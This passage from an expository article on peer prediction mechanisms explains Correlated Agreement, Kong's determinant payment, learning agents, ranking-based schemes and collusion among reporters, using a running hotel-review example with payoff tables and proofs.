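The paper's solution, the *Correlated Agreement* mechanism, keeps the credits and deductions but changes what counts as a match. Two reports match if their entry in the Delta matrix is positive, whether or not they are the same word. In the example, "poor" matches only "poor", while "fair" and "great" match themselves and each other. For the guests with opposite tastes, "good" matches "bad", so the designer pays them when their reports differ.

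| What both guests do | Dasgupta-Ghosh | Correlated Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Call great stays "fair" | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Call fair stays "poor" | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Always say "great" | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the guests do, each pair of signals leads to a pair of reports that either agree or don't. The expected payment is therefore the sum of some entries in the Delta matrix, or a weighted sum if the guests randomise. It can't exceed the sum of all the positive entries, which is exactly what honest guests earn. If one guest's reports ignore her stays, the expected payment is a sum of whole rows or columns of the matrix, each of which sums to zero. Correlated Agreement is therefore informed-truthful for every joint table in which the signals are correlated at all.

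The designer needs to know only the signs of the matrix entries, not their sizes, so the same signs can serve for guests of varying reliability. The guests don't need to know the sizes either, as long as they trust the designer to have the signs right.

A drawback of Correlated Agreement is that it may not reward every distinction. In the example, "fair" and "great" agree with the same reports, so Alice loses nothing by reporting one instead of the other. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the mechanism makes honesty strictly best if no two rows and no two columns of the sign matrix are identical. Grades from 1 to 5 meet this condition if each grade agrees only with itself and its neighbours. A 1 then agrees with 1 and 2, while a 2 agrees with 1, 2 and 3. For about half of the questions in the course data, every grade had a different pattern of agreement.

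Better scores would not fully solve the problem. To be strongly truthful in the hotel example, a scheme would have to pay honest guests more than three other pairs: two guests who both call great stays "fair", two who both call fair stays "great", and a pair in which only one guest swaps the two words. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* proves that for a table of this form, no set of scores for credits and deductions can do all three, even if the designer knows every entry, so she has to give up at least one. The Dasgupta-Ghosh scheme rewards Alice for distinguishing fair from great if Bob does so too, but pays them more if they both stop. Correlated Agreement removes the gain from stopping, but also removes the reward for making the distinction.

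### Learning the signs from the reports

A designer who doesn't know the signs can estimate them. She splits the questions at random into two halves and calculates a Delta matrix from the reports in each. She then scores each half using the signs from the other.

Even if guests could choose the signs by distorting the estimates, no combination of signs and strategies would pay them more than honest reports scored with the correct signs. The remaining risk is that honest reports produce the wrong signs by chance.

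With known signs, two questions are enough, if the designer compares Alice's report about one hotel with Bob's reports about both. With estimated signs, the guarantee is only approximate for any finite list. Let *n* be the number of possible answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* shows that a number of questions proportional to

*n*³ ln(1/δ) / ε²

is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that no pair of strategies earns more than ε above honesty. Halving ε multiplies the number by four, and going from two answers to five multiplies it by about 16.

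In the hotel example with the answers "good" and "bad", the correlation is strong enough that about 20 shared hotels put the estimate two standard errors above zero. The link between "fair" and "great" is weak, with an entry of only 0.02, so reaching two standard errors takes about 470 hotels in each half. Two people labelling images could answer that many of the same questions, but two travellers couldn't visit that many of the same hotels. The signs that are hardest to estimate also matter least. If the designer wrongly treats "fair" and "great" as disagreeing, the payment for honesty falls only from 0.24 to 0.20, though the guests can again gain by merging the two answers.

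### Guests who learn by trial and error

So far Alice and Bob have worked out their best strategies in advance. Real people may instead try a strategy, see what it pays and adjust. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two agents who answer one yes-or-no question per round. Each round, Alice chooses among honesty, relabelling, always reporting "good" and always reporting "bad". She gains 1 if her report matches Bob's in the same round and loses 1 if it matches his report from the round before. Afterwards she can work out what each of the four strategies would have paid her.

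The payment gives honesty a growing advantage over the constant answers. If Alice had always said "good", she would have gained 1 each time Bob said "good" and lost 1 in the following round. These gains and losses almost entirely cancel, so her total stays between −1 and 1 however long she plays. If both are honest, she earns about 20.6 over 100 hotels. Relabelling always earns the negative of what honesty earns. Once both guests have done well from honesty, they choose it more often, which increases what it earns them.

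Feng and colleagues prove that this process ends, with probability 1, in either joint honesty or joint relabelling. The proof requires that each kind of match between the signals is more likely than either kind of mismatch, as in the hotel table. Each agent must also choose by accumulated payoffs alone, and the chance of choosing any other option must fall quickly enough as the best option's lead grows. A common rule that weights options exponentially by their past payoffs meets this requirement. The designer can recognise relabelling if she knows which answer should be more common. Here honest guests say "good" 59% of the time, and guests who relabel say it 41% of the time.

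Assuming that learners have *no regret*, a weaker and more familiar condition, isn't enough to guarantee honesty. Learners have no regret if, in the long run, no single fixed option would have earned them more on average. Feng and colleagues show that, for any scheme that looks back a fixed number of rounds, two such learners can follow a sequence of reports agreed in advance and never become honest.

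The evidence from simulations is weak. Feng and colleagues ran each learning rule 400 times for 800 rounds, but they explain in a revised version of the paper that the simulated signals broke the assumption about matches and mismatches. They also counted a run as converged whenever both agents settled on the same option, even an uninformative one. In the revision, they added the requirement about how quickly exploration fades, after a reader found a gap in the original proof. It is still unknown whether any scheme leads learners to honesty when there are more than two answers.

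### Rankings and comparisons

Sometimes the designer only wants to know which hotels are better than others. If nothing distinguishes two hotels beforehand, each is equally likely to be ranked higher, so two reports agree by chance exactly half the time. The designer knows this rate without estimating it and can go back to simple matching.

Chen and colleagues build on this in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*. Alice and Bob each rank the same hotels. For every pair of hotels, each gains 1 if they order the two the same way and loses 1 otherwise. If Alice ranks three hotels A, B, C and Bob ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each earns 1. The total is a version of *Kendall's tau*, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are.

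Rankings avoid the problem in the earlier example, where someone just above the cut-off of 0.1 expected the other person to be below it. Suppose Alice compares two hotels, with quality and noise again drawn from standard normal distributions. Even if she finds one only slightly better, she thinks Bob is a little more likely than not to agree. On average, honest guests agree on two-thirds of pairs. Four hotels make six pairs, so each guest earns 2 on average.

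The result requires that the hotels look alike beforehand, and that swapping two of a guest's impressions so that they contradict the true order makes those impressions less likely. Standard models of ranking meet these conditions, including ones where Alice is a more careful judge than Bob. If Bob is honest, honesty then maximises Alice's average payment. It also gives her at least as good a chance as any other ranking of reaching any given amount, so the guarantee covers people who dislike risk.

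The scheme also accepts coarser reports, such as a list of the best three hotels or a division into "accept", "borderline" and "reject". If Alice and Bob have visited different hotels, the designer scores only the pairs that both have ranked. An earlier scheme for comparisons needs three people because it scores one person's comparison against related comparisons by two others.

Simple matching also brings back the problem of fixed answers. If both guests rank the four hotels alphabetically, they agree on all six pairs and earn 6 instead of 2. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the items different random labels for each person. If the guests can't coordinate on the labels, they earn more by both being honest than by any other strategy except both reversing their rankings. When raters compare answers from a language model, the designer can also rephrase the answers so that the raters can't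 use the wording to coordinate. Hotels are harder to disguise because guests know the names of the ones they have stayed in.

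## Many questions with no assumption about correlation: the determinant payment

Paying for agreement beyond chance works only if Alice and Bob tend to agree, and Correlated Agreement requires the designer to know or learn the signs of the Delta matrix. Kong found a payment that requires neither condition and works with four hotels when the answers are yes or no.

### Paying for shared information

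Kong's payment follows a principle that Kong and Schoenebeck proposed, which is to pay each person for how much her reports and the other person's reveal about each other. The designer needs a measure of this with two properties:

- It is zero if the two people's reports are independent, and never negative.
- Garbling either person's reports cannot raise it. This is the *data processing inequality*.

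Suppose the designer could pay Alice exactly such a measure. Alice can report her signals or a garbled version of them, and the garbled version never pays more, so she can do no better than to report honestly, whatever rule Bob follows. The same inequality applies to Bob's reports, so no pair of strategies pays more than joint honesty.

The best-known measure of this kind is Shannon's mutual information, which is 0.092 for the hotel with the 0.7 prior. If Alice reports half of her bad stays as "good", it falls to 0.033. Another measure is the sum of the absolute values of the Delta matrix's entries. Correlated Agreement pays honest guests half of this sum.

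Kong and Schoenebeck point out that the principle isn't yet a mechanism, because these measures depend on the joint table and the designer sees only a list of reports. She needs an *unbiased estimator*, which here is a payment rule whose average payment equals the measure for every table the guests might have.

### Why Shannon's measure doesn't work

When guests report on a fixed number of hotels, *k*, only some measures have an unbiased estimator. The probability of any particular list of reports is a product of *k* entries from the joint table. The average payment is the sum of these products, each multiplied by what the designer pays for that list, so it is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the table's entries. Every such polynomial also has an unbiased estimator, because the designer can estimate any product of up to *k* entries by using one hotel for each entry and checking whether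 they all produced the matching reports.

Shannon's measure contains logarithms and isn't a polynomial. One way to see this is to take two guests who always agree and have a bad stay with probability *p*. Their mutual information is

−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which rises infinitely steeply as *p* leaves zero. No polynomial does that. No payment rule for a fixed number of hotels can therefore average exactly Shannon's measure. The logarithmic payment based on Bob's two forecasts did so with one hotel, but only because Bob's forecasts supplied the probabilities.

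The designer might instead calculate the mutual information of the frequencies she observes. With four hotels, this would pay honest guests 0.225 on average. But it would also pay 0.164 to two guests who toss coins, because short lists of random reports usually look somewhat related. Guests who stayed at home and tossed coins would therefore lose only about a quarter of their payment. The error shrinks as the list grows, but for any fixed length the guarantee is only approximate.

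### The determinant payment

Kong's solution is a measure that is a polynomial, the square of the joint table's determinant. If there are *n* possible answers, the mechanism works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob report on the same hotels, at least 2*n* of them, each in a separate random order.
2. The designer splits the hotels into two groups of at least *n*.
3. For each group, she draws up a table with a row for each answer Alice could give and a column for each answer Bob could give. In each cell, she counts the hotels that received that pair of answers.
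4. She multiplies the determinants of the two tables and pays the result to each guest.

With yes-or-no answers and four hotels, each group has two hotels. A group's determinant is 1 if both guests call the same hotel "good" and the other "bad", −1 if each guest calls one hotel "good" and the other "bad" but they disagree about which, and 0 otherwise.

For honest guests at the hotel with the 0.7 prior, the determinant of a group is 1 with probability 2 × 0.451 × 0.271 = 0.244 and −1 with probability 2 × 0.139² = 0.039. The payment is the product of two such numbers:

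| Payment | How it happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both determinants are 1, or both are −1 | 0.061 |
| −1 | One is 1 and the other −1 | 0.019 |
| 0 | At least one is 0 | 0.920 |

Each guest's expected payment is therefore 0.061 − 0.019 = 0.042. A guest who always says "good" earns 0 every time, because one row or column of each table is empty. Adding 1 to every payment prevents negative payments.

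The two groups are necessary because squaring a single determinant would reward random reports. With one group of two hotels, the squared determinant would average 0.283 for honest guests and 0.25 for two guests who report coin tosses. With two groups, each of the coin tossers' determinants is as likely to be −1 as 1, and the two are independent, so their product averages zero. For honest guests, each determinant averages 0.206, twice the determinant of the joint table, and the product averages 0.206² = 0.042.

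Because the payment multiplies two determinants, it also doesn't matter whether the two people tend to agree or disagree. Kong gives an example with 11 yes-or-no questions and two people who tend to disagree. The determinants are −6 and −4, so the payment is 24. If Alice likes lively hotels and Bob likes quiet ones, they earn as much as two guests with the same taste, and neither gains by reporting the opposite of what they think.

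### Why garbling cannot help

Write *U* for the joint table of Alice's signals and Bob's reports. Alice's strategy is a table *T*, in which each column corresponds to one of her signals and lists the probabilities of the reports she might then make. The joint table of the two guests' *reports* is the matrix product *TU*. Determinants multiply, so

det(*TU*) = det(*T*) × det(*U*).

We still need to show that det(*T*) is between −1 and 1. Its absolute value is the volume of the box whose edges are the columns of *T*. Each column is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at most 1, which means the edge has length at most 1. A box whose edges are no longer than 1 has a volume of at most 1.

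The volume is 1 only if every edge has length 1 and all edges are at right angles. Alice then always gives the same report for the same signal and different reports for different signals, so she is either honest or relabelling. Any other strategy shrinks the square of the determinant, unless it was already zero.

For yes-or-no answers, det(*T*) is Alice's gap from the last section. The payment for four hotels averages

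0.042 × (Alice's gap)² × (Bob's gap)².

Alice's average payment then depends on both strategies as follows:

| What Bob does | Alice is honest | Alice calls half her bad stays "good" | Alice always says "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.042 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Calls half his bad stays "good" | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Relabels | 0.042 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Always says "good" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Honesty is dominant because it is never worse than another strategy in any row. But in the bottom row, all strategies pay the same. If Bob's reports carry no information, the determinant is zero whatever Alice does, so she earns no more by being honest than by always reporting "good" without gathering any information.

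Kong's definition of dominance allows for such ties. It requires honesty to pay strictly more than any strategy except relabelling, but only if Alice believes that Bob is an honest *informative peer*, which here means that the determinant of their joint table isn't zero.

Squaring also weakens the incentive when signals are only loosely related. The strict and lenient guests have a determinant of 0.04, so each earns only 0.0064 on average from four hotels. Guests with the usual habits earn 0.0078 if 90% of the hotels on the list are good.

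### The smallest number of questions

Paying for agreement beyond chance takes two or three questions, but it relies on an assumption about the correlation. Aznag and colleagues prove that at least four questions are needed without such an assumption. They require that garbling never raises the expected payment, whatever the joint table is, and that independent reports earn zero on average. With three or fewer questions, any payment that meets both requirements gives everyone zero on average.

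For yes-or-no answers, let the joint table's entries be *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The reports are independent exactly when *ad* − *bc* is zero. The expected payment must be zero there, and any polynomial that is zero there has *ad* − *bc* as a factor. The expected payment can't be negative, because Alice could then raise it to zero by ignoring her stays. But *ad* − *bc* changes sign when the correlation does, so it must appear as a factor at least twice. The square (*ad* − *bc*)² has degree four, so it takes four questions.

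With four questions, nothing else fits into the polynomial except a constant, so the squared determinant is the only possible measure apart from its scale. It is also the only one with five questions. The sixth question makes others possible. Aznag and colleagues give an example that multiplies the squared determinant by

1 + (Alice's share of "good" − her share of "bad")² + (the same for Bob)².

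At the hotel with the 0.7 prior, this factor is 1.065, so honest guests would earn 6.5% more than under the squared determinant at the same scale.

The designer can also make the payment less erratic. Kong's rule depends on which hotels happen to fall into which group. Aznag and colleagues average the payment over every possible order of the hotels. With four hotels there are three ways to split them into pairs, and the averages are:

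| The four pairs of reports (Alice's first) | Payment |
|---|---|
| Two "good, good" and two "bad, bad" | 2/3 |
| Two "good, bad" and two "bad, good" | 2/3 |
| One of each possible pair | −1/3 |
| Anything else | 0 |

Honest guests are still paid 0.042 on average, but the variance of their payment falls from 0.078 to 0.045. No other unbiased rule for the same measure and number of questions has a lower variance.

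For *k* hotels, let *w* be the number that both guests call "good", *z* the number that both call "bad", and *x* and *y* the numbers in the two mixed cases. On the same scale, the averaged payment is

4 [*w*(*w* − 1)*z*(*z* − 1) + *x*(*x* − 1)*y*(*y* − 1) − 2*wxyz*] / [*k*(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)(*k* − 3)].

If 20 hotels give counts of 9, 5, 3 and 3, for example, each guest earns 0.023.

Sometimes the designer knows the payment before the guests have finished. If both guests call the first three hotels "good", the payment will be zero whatever they report about the fourth, so she can stop. At the hotel with the 0.7 prior, she can skip the fourth question 43% of the time. The average number of questions is then 3.57, and it is at most 3.75 for any joint table. Aznag and colleagues suggest using the saved questions to ask a fifth in a quarter of cases, which keeps the average at four or below and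 lowers the variance further.

### Three or more answers

With *n* possible answers, Kong's mechanism needs 2*n* questions, so a five-star scale needs ten. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, also by Kong, proves that no payment with the same guarantees works with fewer questions. Kong worked on the proofs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and a computer has checked the main results.

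The minimum number of questions is enough for the guarantee, but the payment can then be zero almost every time. Suppose Alice and Bob always agree, and all five star ratings are equally common. With ten hotels, the payment is zero unless each group of five contains every rating once. A given group does so with probability 0.038, and both groups do with probability 0.0015, or about once in 680 lists.

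The payment is smaller still for the guests who describe their stays as poor, fair or great. The determinant of their joint table is 0.0012, so each guest earns 0.00005 on average for reporting on six hotels. To raise this to 1 euro, the designer would have to multiply every payment by about 19,000.

In principle, though, the determinant payment falls to zero if both of these guests call their great stays "fair", because nobody uses the word "great" and the table has an empty row. In the last section, the payment for agreement beyond chance rose when both guests did this, and Correlated Agreement paid the same either way. Both guests' determinant payments also fall to zero if only one of them merges the two answers. However, a guest who swaps "fair" and "great" loses nothing, even if the other guest doesn't swap them.

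The determinant can be zero even when honest reports are informative. The example in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures*, with hotel ratings as labels, is this joint table, in eighteenths:

| | Bob: poor | Bob: fair | Bob: great |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: poor** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Alice: fair** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Alice: great** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After a poor stay, Alice thinks Bob is three times as likely to have had a poor stay as a great one. After a great stay, she thinks the reverse. Each of her signals leads to a different belief about Bob, so the Miller method would work. But the middle row is the average of the other two, so the determinant is zero and guests earn nothing on average, whether or not they are honest. Correlated Agreement with the right signs would pay honest guests 0.111.

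The same holds for other payments of this kind. Suppose Alice never has a fair stay, but calls a random third of her poor stays and of her great ones "fair". Her reports could produce exactly the table above. Under the data processing inequality, the payment for this table can't exceed the payment for the version in which she never says "fair". *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* shows that any such payment averages zero when a guest has an answer she never uses.

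The reason is that the expected payment is a polynomial, so its slope has no sudden changes. If Alice never says "fair", she can relabel a small random share of her poor stays, or of her great stays, as "fair" without losing information, since the designer could merge "fair" back into the original word. Neither change can therefore affect the expected payment. Because the slope has no jumps, moving probability from "great" to "poor" can't affect it either. Alice could then call every stay "poor" and earn as much as before. But a constant answer earns zero, so she must have been earning zero already. This argument doesn't apply to Shannon's measure, because its slope jumps when an answer drops out of use.

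### Stars and thumbs

Suppose the site asks Alice for one to five stars and Bob for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table of reports is no longer square, so it has no determinant. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures* proves that if a payment uses a fixed number of questions, gives zero for independent reports and never rewards garbling, then the person with the longer scale, here Alice, earns zero on average for every joint table.

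To see why, suppose Alice always knows which thumb Bob will choose. She needs only two of her five answers to pass on everything she knows, so three go unused and the payment averages zero. Every other joint table is a garbled version of such a table, and garbling can't raise the payment above zero.

The designer can still reward Bob, whose scale is shorter. For each pair of ratings on Alice's scale, she squares the determinant of the two-by-two table they form with Bob's answers, then adds up the squares. Four questions are enough to estimate this sum. But with unequal scales, she cannot reward both guests using any fixed number of questions. She can instead put them on the same scale, accept a weaker guarantee or let the number of questions vary.

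### Accepting a weaker guarantee

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures* also describes a payment that takes four questions for scales of any length, equal or not. The designer pays nothing if Alice gives different answers about hotels 1 and 2. If Alice gives the same answer about both, each guest's payment is the sum of these amounts:

- plus 1 if Bob gives the same answer about hotels 1 and 2;
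- minus 2 if he gives the same answer about hotels 1 and 3;
- plus 1 if he gives the same answer about hotels 3 and 4.

On average, this equals the sum of the squared entries of the Delta matrix, a measure known as *quadratic mutual information*. It is positive whenever the guests' signals are related at all. For the table with the zero determinant, it is 0.012. With yes-or-no answers, it is four times the squared determinant, so it is again 0.042 for the hotel with the 0.7 prior.

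With three or more answers, this payment discourages only some kinds of lying. Alice can't gain by relabelling, by ignoring her stays or by randomly mixing the two, but she may gain by merging answers. In the earlier example with poor, fair and great stays, honest guests earn 0.033. If Bob is honest and Alice calls her great stays "fair", she earns 0.043, so honesty isn't an equilibrium there.

### Letting the number of questions vary

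Aznag and colleagues keep the full protection against garbling by making the number of questions depend on the guests' answers. To score Alice, the designer asks both guests about one hotel after another until Alice repeats her answer about the first. Alice gains 1 if Bob's answers about the first and last hotels match, and loses 1 if his answers about the first and second match.

The gain estimates how well Alice's report predicts Bob's, and the loss subtracts what anyone could predict without her. On average, the payment equals how much Alice's report improves a forecast of Bob's, measured by a version of the quadratic rule. If Alice has *n* possible answers, the procedure takes *n* + 1 questions on average. For yes-or-no answers at the hotel with the 0.7 prior, that is three questions, and an honest Alice expects a payment of 0.088. The payment also works for unequal scales, and it averages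 0.037 for the table with the zero determinant.

The designer scores Bob separately, with the roles reversed. Bob can then raise Alice's payment by garbling his own reports, a problem that the determinant avoids. When stays can be poor, fair or great, honest guests earn 0.091 each. If both call great stays "fair", they earn 0.120 each, although either could earn slightly more by switching alone to honest reports. Kong warned about this prisoner's dilemma.

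A faster version needs fewer than three questions on average, and 2.6 at the hotel with the 0.7 prior. The designer asks about two hotels and usually stops there. She continues only if each guest gave the same answer about both hotels, and then asks until Alice repeats her earlier answer. But Alice's payment grows with the number of extra questions. As Aznag and colleagues point out, once Alice has said "good" twice, she can keep saying "bad" and earn more for as long as she is willing to continue. The slower version doesn't reward her for prolonging the questions, though it may have other weaknesses of this kind.

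A low average number of questions is not much of an achievement in itself. The designer can bring the average as close to one as she likes by usually asking one question and paying nothing, and occasionally running the full procedure with a much larger payment. This keeps the expected payment the same but raises its variance.

### Guests who look at all their stays first

Kong's guarantee assumes that each guest applies one rule to every hotel. Frongillo found that honesty remains Alice's best reply even if only Bob applies one rule throughout.

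To see why, take one group of two hotels. If Alice gives both the same answer, the determinant is zero. If she calls one "good" and the other "bad", the determinant averages

(chance that Bob says "good" about the first) − (chance that he says it about the second).

If both her stays were good, these chances are equal and the difference is zero. If one was good and one bad, the difference is 0.764 − 0.339 = 0.425 if she reports honestly and −0.425 if she swaps the answers. With one good and one bad stay in each group, she therefore expects 0.425² = 0.181 from honest reports. She can expect the same if she swaps the answers in both groups, but she cannot expect more.

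However, Alice's answers affect her expected payment only if she had one good and one bad stay in both groups, which happens 23% of the time. Otherwise she earns zero on average whatever she answers, so if both stays in a group were good, she loses nothing by calling one of them bad. Averaging the payment over all three ways to split the hotels helps a little, because her answers then matter whenever she had two good and two bad stays, which happens 35% of the time.

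With three answers and six hotels, Alice has more ways to lie without lowering her expected payment. She could report honestly on one group of hotels and shift every answer in the other, saying "fair" for poor, "great" for fair and "poor" for great. The shift doesn't change the sign of the determinant, so her expected payment stays the same. She can do this only if she knows how the designer will split the hotels.

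The guarantee fails altogether if Bob doesn't apply one rule throughout. Suppose he reports "good, bad, good, bad" whatever his stays were like. An honest Alice earns zero on average, but if she copies his pattern she earns 1 every time. So honesty is no longer dominant, and two guests who agree on this pattern each earn about 24 times as much as two honest guests. As before, giving each guest the hotels in a separate random order prevents this, unless the guests can recognise the hotels.

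According to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, the determinant payment is also one of the schemes that generally stop being truthful when agents have more distinct impressions than available answers. The calculation above shows how this happens. Suppose Alice had two good stays in one group, one superb and one barely good. She thinks Bob will say "good" with probability 0.9 for the superb hotel and 0.6 for the other. If she honestly calls both "good", the determinant for that group is zero. If she calls the barely good one "bad", its expected value is 0.3. With one ordinary good stay and one bad stay in the other group, the lie raises her expected payment from zero to 0.3 × 0.425 = 0.128.

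## Ruling out coordinated and uninformative answers

At the hotel with the 0.7 prior, two honest guests each score −0.585 on average under the Miller method with the logarithmic rule. If both say "good" regardless of their stays, each always scores ln 0.764 = −0.269. Neither gains by switching alone, because a guest who says "bad" while the other says "good" scores −1.082. After the designer adds 1.446 to make all payments positive, each guest earns 1.18 euros if both always say "good", compared with an average of 0.86 euros if both report honestly.

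A truthful equilibrium tells Alice to be honest if she expects Bob to be honest. It gives her no reason to expect that, and here both guests would prefer the other equilibrium. How serious this is depends on the scheme. The table shows what each guest earns on average, per hotel except in the last row:

| Scheme | Both honest | Both always "good" | Both relabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying 1 euro for a match | 0.722 | 1 | 0.722 |
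| Miller method, logarithmic rule | −0.585 | −0.269 | −0.611 |
| Match divided by forecast | 1.80 | 2 | 1.80 |
| Change in the other's forecast, with forecasts at 5% weight | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.206 | 0 | 0.206 |
| Determinant payment, four hotels | 0.042 | 0 | 0.042 |

The last three schemes compare the two reports with what Bob expected beforehand or with his reports on other hotels, so always giving the same answer earns nothing. Only the Miller method pays less for relabelling than for honesty, and it is the only one in the table that uses the prior.

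### One answer each

If the designer asks one question and collects only each guest's answer, she can't remove the problem by choosing better payments. Jurca and Faltings (2014) report in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* that whenever a yes-or-no scheme scores each person against one other person, some dishonest equilibrium pays more than honesty.

The payment thresholds from earlier explain why. For honesty to be a strict equilibrium, the threshold must lie between Alice's two beliefs about Bob, so both *G* and *B* must be positive. Whatever Bob says, then, Alice earns more by matching him than by differing. An honest Alice sometimes differs. Since Bob says "good" 59% of the time, her average payment is less than

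0.59 × (payment for matching on "good") + 0.41 × (payment for matching on "bad").

This weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two payments, and two guests collect that payment every time if they both always give the answer that earns it.

Jurca and Faltings give an example with a plumber who is probably good. The scheme pays $1.54 if two customers both report good work, $2.62 if both report bad work, and nothing if they differ. Honest customers average $1.40. Customers would earn more if both always praised the plumber, and most if both always complained.

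### What a known prior can repair

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) lists every equilibrium of the Miller method for yes-or-no questions, assuming that people are alike and their signals are positively correlated. There are between seven and nine. The hotel with the logarithmic payments has nine: honesty, relabelling, the two constant answers, and five in which guests randomise. In one of these five, guests report good stays honestly and call a third of bad stays "good". Alice is then exactly at the payment threshold after a bad stay, so she doesn't mind which answer she gives.

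Their repair has two parts. The designer first chooses a payment table under which honesty beats every equilibrium except the constant answers. This is possible if the two answers aren't equally common. For the hotel, one such table is:

| | Bob says "good" | Bob says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice says "good"** | 0.82 | 0 |
| **Alice says "bad"** | 0.32 | 1 |

The threshold here is 2/3. Relabelling is no longer an equilibrium. If Bob relabels, a guest with a bad stay expects him to say "good" with probability only 0.661, and so prefers to say "bad". Honest guests earn 0.685, and the best remaining equilibrium in which reports depend on the guests' stays pays 0.650.

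Always saying "bad" still pays 1, so the second part fines each person whenever all the others give the same answer. Nobody can affect her own fine, so the equilibria stay the same. In a large group, honest people are rarely unanimous, so the fine falls almost entirely on groups that have settled on a constant answer. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 people are enough in an example where the share of "yes" answers could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

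With two guests, "all the others" means only Bob, so his answer is always unanimous and honest guests would pay the fine every time. Basing the fine on which answer Bob gives wouldn't help, because the argument about matching covers every possible payment table. The designer can instead look for unanimity across Bob's answers about several hotels. If the designer fines Alice when Bob gives the same answer for every one of ten hotels, an honest Bob triggers the fine only about 0.5% of the time.

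*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes a forecast-based solution for designers who don't know the prior. Everyone receives an extra payment that is higher when two other people who gave different answers also made different forecasts. If the whole group gives the same answer, there is no extra payment. This method too needs more than two people, since Alice's extra payment depends on comparing two others.

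### Why relabelling can pay as much as honesty

Kong and Schoenebeck also prove the limit on relabelling that earlier sections relied on. For any given relabelling, a scheme that runs without the prior pays at least as much for the relabelling as for honesty under at least one prior the agents might share. If honesty is a strict equilibrium under all these priors, so is the relabelling. The theorem also covers schemes that ask for forecasts.

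The proof compares two worlds that look the same to the designer. In the first, the hotel has the usual joint table and both guests are honest. In the second, good and bad stays are swapped in the table, so both guests have a good stay with probability 0.271 and a bad one with probability 0.451, and both relabel, each reporting the opposite of the stay they had. The reports have the same probabilities in both worlds, and a guest about to say "good" has the same belief about what the other will say. The payments, and the gain from any change of report, must therefore be the same in both worlds.

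Now suppose that some scheme always paid more for honesty. Then:

1. In the first world, honesty pays more than relabelling.
2. Relabelling in the first world produces the same reports as honesty in the second, so it pays the same.
3. In the second world, honesty pays more than relabelling.
4. Relabelling in the second world produces the same reports as honesty in the first.

Honest reporting in the first world would then have to pay more than itself, which is impossible. With three or more answers, repeating the relabelling until every word has its original meaning again leads to the same contradiction.

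One reply is that relabelling takes as much effort as honesty and earns no more, since both guests must still pay attention to their stays and then translate what they observed. The designer also loses no information if she can work out the code. Kong and Schoenebeck add that relabelling is unnatural and risky because it requires extreme coordination. This argument is more convincing for strangers in a crowd than for two people who know each other. Such a pair could easily agree on a code, though they would need a motive from outside the scheme to do so.

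Under the determinant payment, Alice loses nothing by swapping her answers while Bob stays honest, so relabelling doesn't need coordination. A rival hotelier who offered her one cent for each "bad" could therefore raise her share of bad reports from 41% to 59%. Under agreement beyond chance, the same switch would cost her 0.41 euros per hotel.

Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, object to the determinant payment for this reason. They study people paid to verify computations on a blockchain, a shared record with no central authority. Under the determinant payment, a malicious verifier who calls valid results invalid and invalid ones valid still earns the maximum. Their own scheme for two verifiers uses a largely known prior, because the system inserts test items at a fixed rate. If one verifier is honest, the other can expect a positive payment only by being honest too.

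Making a frequency-weighted payment for matching reports and charging a fee of 1 euro does the same for the hotel. If Bob is honest, Alice expects to earn 0.43 euros by reporting honestly, nothing by always giving the same answer, and −0.43 euros by relabelling. But this protects the designer against only one dishonest guest, because if both always say "bad", each earns 1.44 euros.

A designer with many questions needs little knowledge to break the tie between honesty and relabelling. Suppose she knows that guests have more good stays than bad ones. She can pay for agreement beyond chance and add 10 cents to each guest's payment whenever the other says "good". Neither guest can raise their own bonus, so the bonus doesn't change their incentives. Joint honesty now pays each guest 0.265 per hotel, joint relabelling 0.247 and always saying "good" 0.10. No other strategies based on the guests'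 stays pay more than 0.265.

### Two people who can make a deal

In a fixed pair, Alice knows that Bob's report will determine her payment, and his payment depends on her report. If they were paired at random from a crowd, she wouldn't know whose report would determine her payment.

Jurca and Faltings classify collusion by how many people take part, whether they can play different roles, and whether they can pay each other. They regard the case where everyone colludes and can share the money as hopeless, because the group then acts like one person with several accounts. Two guests who confer before reporting are in this position. They will submit whichever pair of reports earns the highest total payment, regardless of how their stays went. They can then easily arrange the fixed patterns that earn far more than honesty under the determinant payment.

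Jurca and Faltings counter weaker forms of collusion by scoring each report against at least four others, so their scheme needs at least five reporters. Since even an excellent plumber sometimes does a bad job, they pay more for agreeing with all but one of the others than for agreeing with all of them. A group that always gives the same answer therefore misses the highest payment.

Some schemes make deals especially profitable. When the designer divides the payment for a match by the other person's forecast, each guest can inflate the other's payment by forecasting that the agreed answer is unlikely. Since each does this for the other, they don't need to pay each other.

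Capping the reward for a match at 5 euros reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The guests can both forecast 20% and earn 5.36 euros each under the quadratic rule, compared with 1.80 if they are honest. Alice could break the deal by giving an accurate forecast, but she would gain only 0.64 euros. If Bob did the same next time, she would lose 4 euros.

Under the payment based on changes in Bob's forecast, the designer cannot both prevent deals and pay honest guests more than guests who always say "good". Preventing deals requires scoring Bob's forecasts by the logarithmic rule at full weight, but honest guests earn more only if forecasts count for less than about 7% of full weight.

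### Answering from the name on the door

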